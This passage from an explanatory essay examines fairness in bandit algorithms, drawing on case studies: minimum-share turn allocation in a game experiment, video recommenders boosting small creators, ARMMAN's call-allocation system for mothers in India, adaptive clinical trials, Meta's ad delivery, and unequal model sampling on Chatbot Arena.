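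The algorithm divides the game into short blocks of rounds. With a 25 per cent minimum, a block has four rounds. The first always goes to one player and the third to the other, and UCB chooses who gets the second and the fourth. A player therefore never waits more than three rounds, whereas Fair-Learn allows long gaps. With a 50 per cent minimum, the players simply alternate. The worst-case fair-benchmark regret is of order √(KT ln T), the same as for UCB without a minimum.

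The minimum affected how much the weaker player of each pair trusted the system. Weaker players trusted it more with a 33 per cent minimum than with 25 per cent (p = 0.037). The difference between 50 and 25 per cent was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.061). The evidence is thin, since the overall test across the three groups gives a p-value of about 0.045. (The paper prints 0.025, which doesn't match its own test statistic.)

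Perceived fairness didn't differ significantly between the three minimums. But under the 25 per cent minimum, weaker players rated their own treatment 3.97 out of 7, compared with 4.82 for stronger players. One participant noticed that the better player got more turns, "Which makes sense but was why it felt unfair."

The researchers expected higher minimums to lower team scores, but found no significant difference, and the median score rose with the minimum. Weaker players scored less per turn when the minimum was lower, perhaps because they were discouraged and tried less hard. The bias that Nie and colleagues described, which can't arise when players strictly alternate, could also have lowered their averages. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

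Every group in the experiment had a guaranteed minimum share of turns, because in pilot games plain UCB divided the turns much as it did with a 25 per cent minimum. This is expected in theory for such a short game, since after 15 turns each, UCB's margin of error is 0.95, nearly the whole range of the rewards. The study therefore tested mild inequality, and provides little evidence about a worker who gets almost nothing after a million tasks.

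### Creators who get more viewers

The players had also agreed to a single short game for a dollar, so the study couldn't test whether neglected people leave. Video platforms offer a closer test. Their recommender systems rank videos by how much each viewer is likely to watch, like or share them, and learn from the response. These systems are much more complicated than UCB or EXP3, but they face the same trade-off as a bandit algorithm. The videos are the arms, and their creators are the people with a claim to exposure.

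Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, analysed two randomised experiments that a large Asian platform ran in 2022. Both concerned creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99 per cent of the platform's creators. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* reports an experiment on the most popular creators. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, tested a new system on Kwai, a video app with over 100 million users.

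| Experiment | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, viewers | Removed half of small creators' videos from some viewers' feeds | Those viewers watched 0.33% longer |
| Hu and colleagues, creators | Ranked some small creators' videos higher | Those creators uploaded 5.87% more videos |
| *The Impact of Recommender Systems* | Removed some very popular creators from some users' feeds | Those users watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more videos |
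| Chen and colleagues | Reserved 2% of views for matching new videos with likely fans | 2.9% more creators uploaded on a given day |

All four results are causal, and together they support both sides of the dispute. Showing more videos from small creators reduces viewing, at least in the short run. Viewers finished about 16 per cent of small creators' videos and 36 per cent of everyone else's. However, removing small creators' videos reduced viewing by about 0.1 per cent among the most active viewers, who account for 42 per cent of all watch time. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to a taste for variety, since small creators cover a wider range of topics.

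Creators also respond to exposure, but weakly. In the second experiment, the boosted creators got 266 per cent more exposure than the others but made only about 6 per cent more videos. The boost worked better for creators who were already more popular, so a minimum share may do least for less popular creators, who need it most.

That experiment probably overstates the benefit, because some of the boosted creators' extra views came from the creators they were being compared with. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing both users and creators into groups, so that users in one group saw only that group's creators.

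DualRec reverses the usual search by searching for users to suit a video. When a creator uploads a video, it looks for 200 users who are likely to visit the app soon and to like or comment on the video, and moves the video up in their feeds. With the first version, 11.7 per cent more new videos reached 1,000 views. DualRec supplied at most 200 of each video's views, so the ordinary recommender must have supplied the rest, after the early views provided evidence that these videos were worth recommending.

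The number of active creators, the closest of these measures to retention, rose gradually over the 21 days of the main test. The comparison system already favoured new videos with few views, so the gain might be larger over a system that didn't. The researchers, most of whom work for Kwai's owner, Kuaishou, say user satisfaction didn't fall, but they don't give the figures.

A recommender can also keep showing content after the rule that forced it to do so has ended. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a randomised "sleep reminder" campaign meant to reduce late-night use of a video platform. The campaign raised late-night engagement by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and the increase continued for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues explain that the campaign made the recommender try content it would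 rarely have shown, and that the recommender kept showing this content because it turned out to be popular.

This supports Komiyama and Noda's case for temporary help, if an arm is better than the algorithm's estimate. It is also a warning to platforms that guarantee exposure for other purposes, because the algorithm will use what it learns to raise engagement.

None of these experiments tested guaranteeing every creator a minimum share of exposure. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) works out the effect of such a guarantee in an invented market with three creators, who tend to leave if they get less than 10 per cent of the exposure. Without the guarantee, the broadly popular creator gets 95 per cent, a niche creator gets 5 per cent and a third, whom no viewer likes, gets nothing, so the last two almost certainly leave. The guarantee keeps the niche creator but also forces the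 platform to show the one no viewer likes. The sharp threshold is an assumption, and creators in the real experiments responded to exposure much less sharply.

Sinha assumes that people doing paid tasks quit when they get too little work, as do Li, Liu and Ji. Hu and colleagues cite a field experiment at Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, in which Bai and others found in 2022 that workers thought task assignment by an algorithm was fairer than assignment by a human, and were more productive under it. The experiment didn't test whether equal shares of work keep workers from leaving.

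### Choosing which mothers to call

In India, the charity ARMMAN uses a bandit algorithm in a health programme that sends recorded advice to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers, most of them poor. About 22 per cent drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but there are far too few workers to call everyone. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe the system, SAHELI, which has chosen whom to call since April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers.

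Each mother is an arm and each call is a pull. The bandit is "restless" because mothers' behaviour changes whether or not anyone calls them. A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The system uses details such as her age, education and income to predict how likely she is to switch between being engaged and not engaged, with and without a call. It then ranks the mothers by an index of how much a call would improve their future listening, and health workers call those at the top.

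Suppose one mother will listen with probability 0.9 whether or not anyone calls. A call would raise a second mother's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, and a third's from 0.2 to 0.3. If only next week counted, the second mother would get the call. The third is the most likely to drop out, but a call would do less for her.

The first trial began in April 2021 with 23,003 mothers in three groups. One group got no calls from the programme, a second got calls in a fixed rotation, and in the third the bandit chose which mothers to call. According to *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the last two groups each got about 225 calls a week for seven weeks, and the callers didn't know which group a mother was in.

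| Comparison | Reduction in lost engagement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit against no calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Rotation against no calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Bandit against rotation | 28.3% | 0.098 |

Rotation is the equal-treatment rule in this trial because it gives every mother the same claim to a call. It used as many calls as the bandit but had no detectable effect. The difference between the two was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the trial is only suggestive about how much benefit rotating calls loses.

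Later versions trained the prediction model on the quality of the resulting calls rather than on how accurately it predicted behaviour. In a trial of 9,000 mothers, this reduced lost engagement by 31 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the earlier method.

Verma and colleagues also report effects on health. Among mothers they surveyed after birth, 31 per cent of those called were still taking calcium tablets, against 24 per cent of similar mothers in the control group (p = 0.041). The difference for iron tablets was smaller, 28 against 23 per cent (p = 0.098). About half of the mothers the researchers tried to reach completed the survey. It also covered other health topics, so a few of the differences could be due to chance.

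These results, the strongest for any deployed bandit discussed here, come from concentrating calls on some mothers. Verma and colleagues describe no fairness rule. *Beyond Listenership* (2025), a study of the same programme, cites a proposal for sharing such calls more equitably, but that proposal was tested only in simulation. Its effect on real mothers is unknown, including on those who rank low because the model has learned little about people like them.

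### Clinical trials and the value of the weaker arm

A treatment isn't owed patients, but giving most patients the same treatment makes it harder to prove that it is better. A famous example is a 1985 trial by Bartlett and colleagues, which tested a heart-lung machine on newborns with failing lungs. The trial used a rule called randomised play-the-winner, under which each success raises the chance that the next patient gets the same treatment.

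All eleven babies who got the machine survived, and the one who got conventional treatment died. If the treatments had been equally good and one of the twelve babies was going to die anyway, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one on conventional treatment. The result was weak evidence, although the babies in the trial had fared well under the rule. A British trial reported in 1996 divided 185 babies about evenly between the two treatments and gave much firmer evidence that the machine saves lives.

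The earlier example of two arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 shows how the effect depends on trial size. The table compares UCB1 with an even split and with a 20 per cent minimum, as if each split had been fixed in advance.

| Patients | Method | Patients on the worse drug | Standard error of the difference | Expected successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Even split | 200 | 0.050 | 20 |
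| 400 | UCB1 | 126 | 0.053 | 13 |
| 10,000 | Even split | 5,000 | 0.010 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 20% minimum | 2,000 | 0.012 | 200 |
| 10,000 | UCB1 | 877 | 0.018 | 88 |

In the small trial UCB1 hardly weakens the statistics, because it has had little time to concentrate patients on one drug. In the large trial, an even split of about 3,100 patients would measure the difference between the drugs as precisely as UCB1 does with 10,000. A 20 per cent minimum recovers most of the lost precision. The minimum doesn't protect anyone during the trial, but it helps later patients, whose doctors need to know how much better the drug is. The bias that Nie and colleagues described is a separate problem, and putting more patients on the better drug doesn't remove it.

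### Who sees an advertisement

Theorists often give advertisers as an example of arms with a contractual claim to be shown, but the best-documented harm in advertising falls on the people who don't see an ad. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) summarises audits which found that Meta, the owner of Facebook, delivered housing and job ads unevenly by race and gender even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker, in which a gender-neutral ad for science and technology careers reached more men than women because the algorithm was minimising costs.

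Because the auditors choose the audience, they can attribute the imbalance to the platform's delivery process. Platforms keep that process secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes a bandit algorithm. *Into the Unknown* (2026) lists predicted relevance, competition from other advertisers and different rates of engagement as possible causes. The audits also measure only who saw an ad, so they don't show who missed out on a job or a home as a result.

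The US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Meta over this, and Meta agreed to build a system to reduce the imbalance. It introduced this Variance Reduction System in 2023 for housing ads and later extended it to ads for jobs and credit. The system adjusts the bids that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf, so that each group's share of an ad's views stays close to a baseline. The measure of imbalance, as *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) sets it out, is

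½ · (sum over the groups of |baseline share − actual share|)

If women have a baseline share of 50 per cent and make up 38 per cent of an ad's views, the variance is 12 per cent. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta must keep the variance below 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of ads by gender and 81 per cent by race, so nearly one ad in five can exceed the limit for race.

Meta's ad system applies a fairness rule in practice that resembles the group limits of Celis and colleagues, but it isn't clearly the best one. *Into the Unknown* describes a laboratory comparison in which splitting an ad's budget between demographic groups did better than Meta's system, at a lower cost and with more control for the advertiser.

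Checking such a rule is difficult if the auditor has to guess people's race. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) gives a constructed example in which delivery differs by 7 percentage points and a standard test easily detects the difference. When race is guessed, the measured difference shrinks to 2 points and the test no longer detects it.

### Chatbots that compete for votes

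Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The models are the arms. Developers get data each time their models appear, and a model that appears rarely gets a less certain score.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025. They estimated that Google's models had received 19.2 per cent of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's contests, while the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3 per cent. The site had also effectively stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, and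 it removed open models at a higher rate than proprietary ones.

The study is observational, and many of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. It also objected that open models had received 40.9 per cent of the contests, not 8.8 per cent. Most of the gap arises because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models raises it to 38.6 per cent in Singh and colleagues' own data.

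To test whether the extra data matter, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the training examples from the site. On 500 questions from the site, these versions beat a rival model 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time, respectively. Their scores on an unrelated test of general knowledge fell slightly. Training on the site's data therefore improved results on questions like the site's, but Arena objects that an AI model judged the answers, whereas people vote on the real site. The experiment also doesn't show that Google or OpenAI trained on the data they received.

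LMArena samples models by written weights, not by UCB or EXP3. Its *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 gave a new model a weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, after which models in the top ten had a weight of 3 and others a weight of 1. The weight of 5 supports exploration, the weight of 3 supports exploitation, and the weight of 1 works like a minimum share until the site retires the model. The policy can't be checked against the tenfold difference that Singh and colleagues found between Google's and Reka's peak sampling rates, because they studied an earlier period and the two peaks may fall on different days.

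By April 2026 the rule had moved closer to equal exposure. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says that models are typically sampled uniformly, with new and leading models sampled more often. Another version, the undated *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't mention leading models. Both say that the scoring method reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. Even after reweighting, a model with a tenth as many votes as its rival has a margin of error about three times as wide, and its developer gets a tenth as much data.
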